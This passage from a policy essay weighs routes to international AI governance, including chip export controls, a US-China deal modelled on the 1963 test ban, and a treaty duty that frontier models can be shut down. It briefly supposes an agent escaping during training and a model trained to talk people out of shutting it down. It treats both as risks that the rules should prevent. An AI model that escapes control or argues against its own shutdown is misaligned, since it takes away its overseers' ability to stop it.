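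The treaty's members could refuse to let companies sell models that fail its tests. This would matter to a company that earns a lot in Europe or Japan, but it would not stop an agent that escapes during training in California. Controlling chipmaking equipment might work better. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Declaration, is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure, and restricting supplies for American developers would be far more dangerous for a small ally.

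### Deals between a few powers

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the leading developers. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space is a good precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in Moscow in less than two weeks, and more than 100 other states joined later. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

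The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned the nuclear tests that each of the three governments could detect from outside, and left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. So far, frontier models produce nothing like radioactive fallout that other countries could detect. A satellite may find the data centre, but it cannot show whether the developer has tested the model's shutdown mechanism. Any deal that covers the mechanism would need inspectors, or technical verification methods that both sides trust.

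This route fails if the two governments whose companies lead AI development stay out. If only one signs, its companies fall behind, which was the problem in the example above. If both sign, the companies that matter most would comply, but everyone else loses influence over the text. Neither power would have much reason to include dignity or to promise poorer countries access to the technology, though those countries would still bear part of the risk if the two powers chose badly.

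### One norm, concept by concept

A duty to ensure that models can be shut down is a good test of whether the pattern allows a global consensus, because governments could support it for very different reasons. The simplest version might read, "Developers shall be able to shut down any frontier model." The table shows what each of the five concepts could add to that sentence and who might object.

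| Concept | Possible addition | Likely objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | "including every copy, within one hour" | Developers that let anyone download their models |
| Responsibility | "under a named officer, who tests the mechanism and keeps records" | Governments that do not want outsiders to see the records |
| Harm | "with a backup for essential services" | Companies that would have to pay for it |
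| Autonomy | "and shall not train a model to talk people out of shutting it down" | Probably few, though the duty is hard to check |
| Dignity | A sentence in the preamble | States that see it as a first step towards further duties |

The addition on control would have the largest effect. Developers cannot recall downloaded models, so requiring control of "every copy" would in practice forbid releasing weights. Many developing countries rely on downloadable Chinese models for access to AI, and a treaty would lose many of those countries unless it kept the Paris Declaration's limit to operations within the developer's control.

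Harm raises a different difficulty, since shutting down a model can hurt people too. If hospitals depend on a model, its developer may hesitate to switch it off during an incident, and a backup would make that decision easier. Some governments would rather have an exception for essential services than a backup, but the exception could grow until the developer could hardly ever switch the model off.

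State autonomy conflicts with the duty more directly. A government that runs its tax office on a foreign model does not want a company in another country to be able to switch that model off, so it will ask for its own copy, which the developer then cannot shut down. One solution is to assign the duty to whoever operates a copy instead of to developers. This respects sovereignty and makes clear who is responsible, but more people then have to carry out the duty correctly, and a single careless operator might be enough for a model to escape.

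Dignity adds nothing to what operators must do, but it could affect how long the duty lasts. A government that wants the off switch only to prevent harm might give it up once a model had proved safer than its human supervisors. A government that thinks people should never have to live under a system nobody can stop would keep it. Both could sign the same sentence today and might discover their disagreement only when somebody proposed removing the switch.
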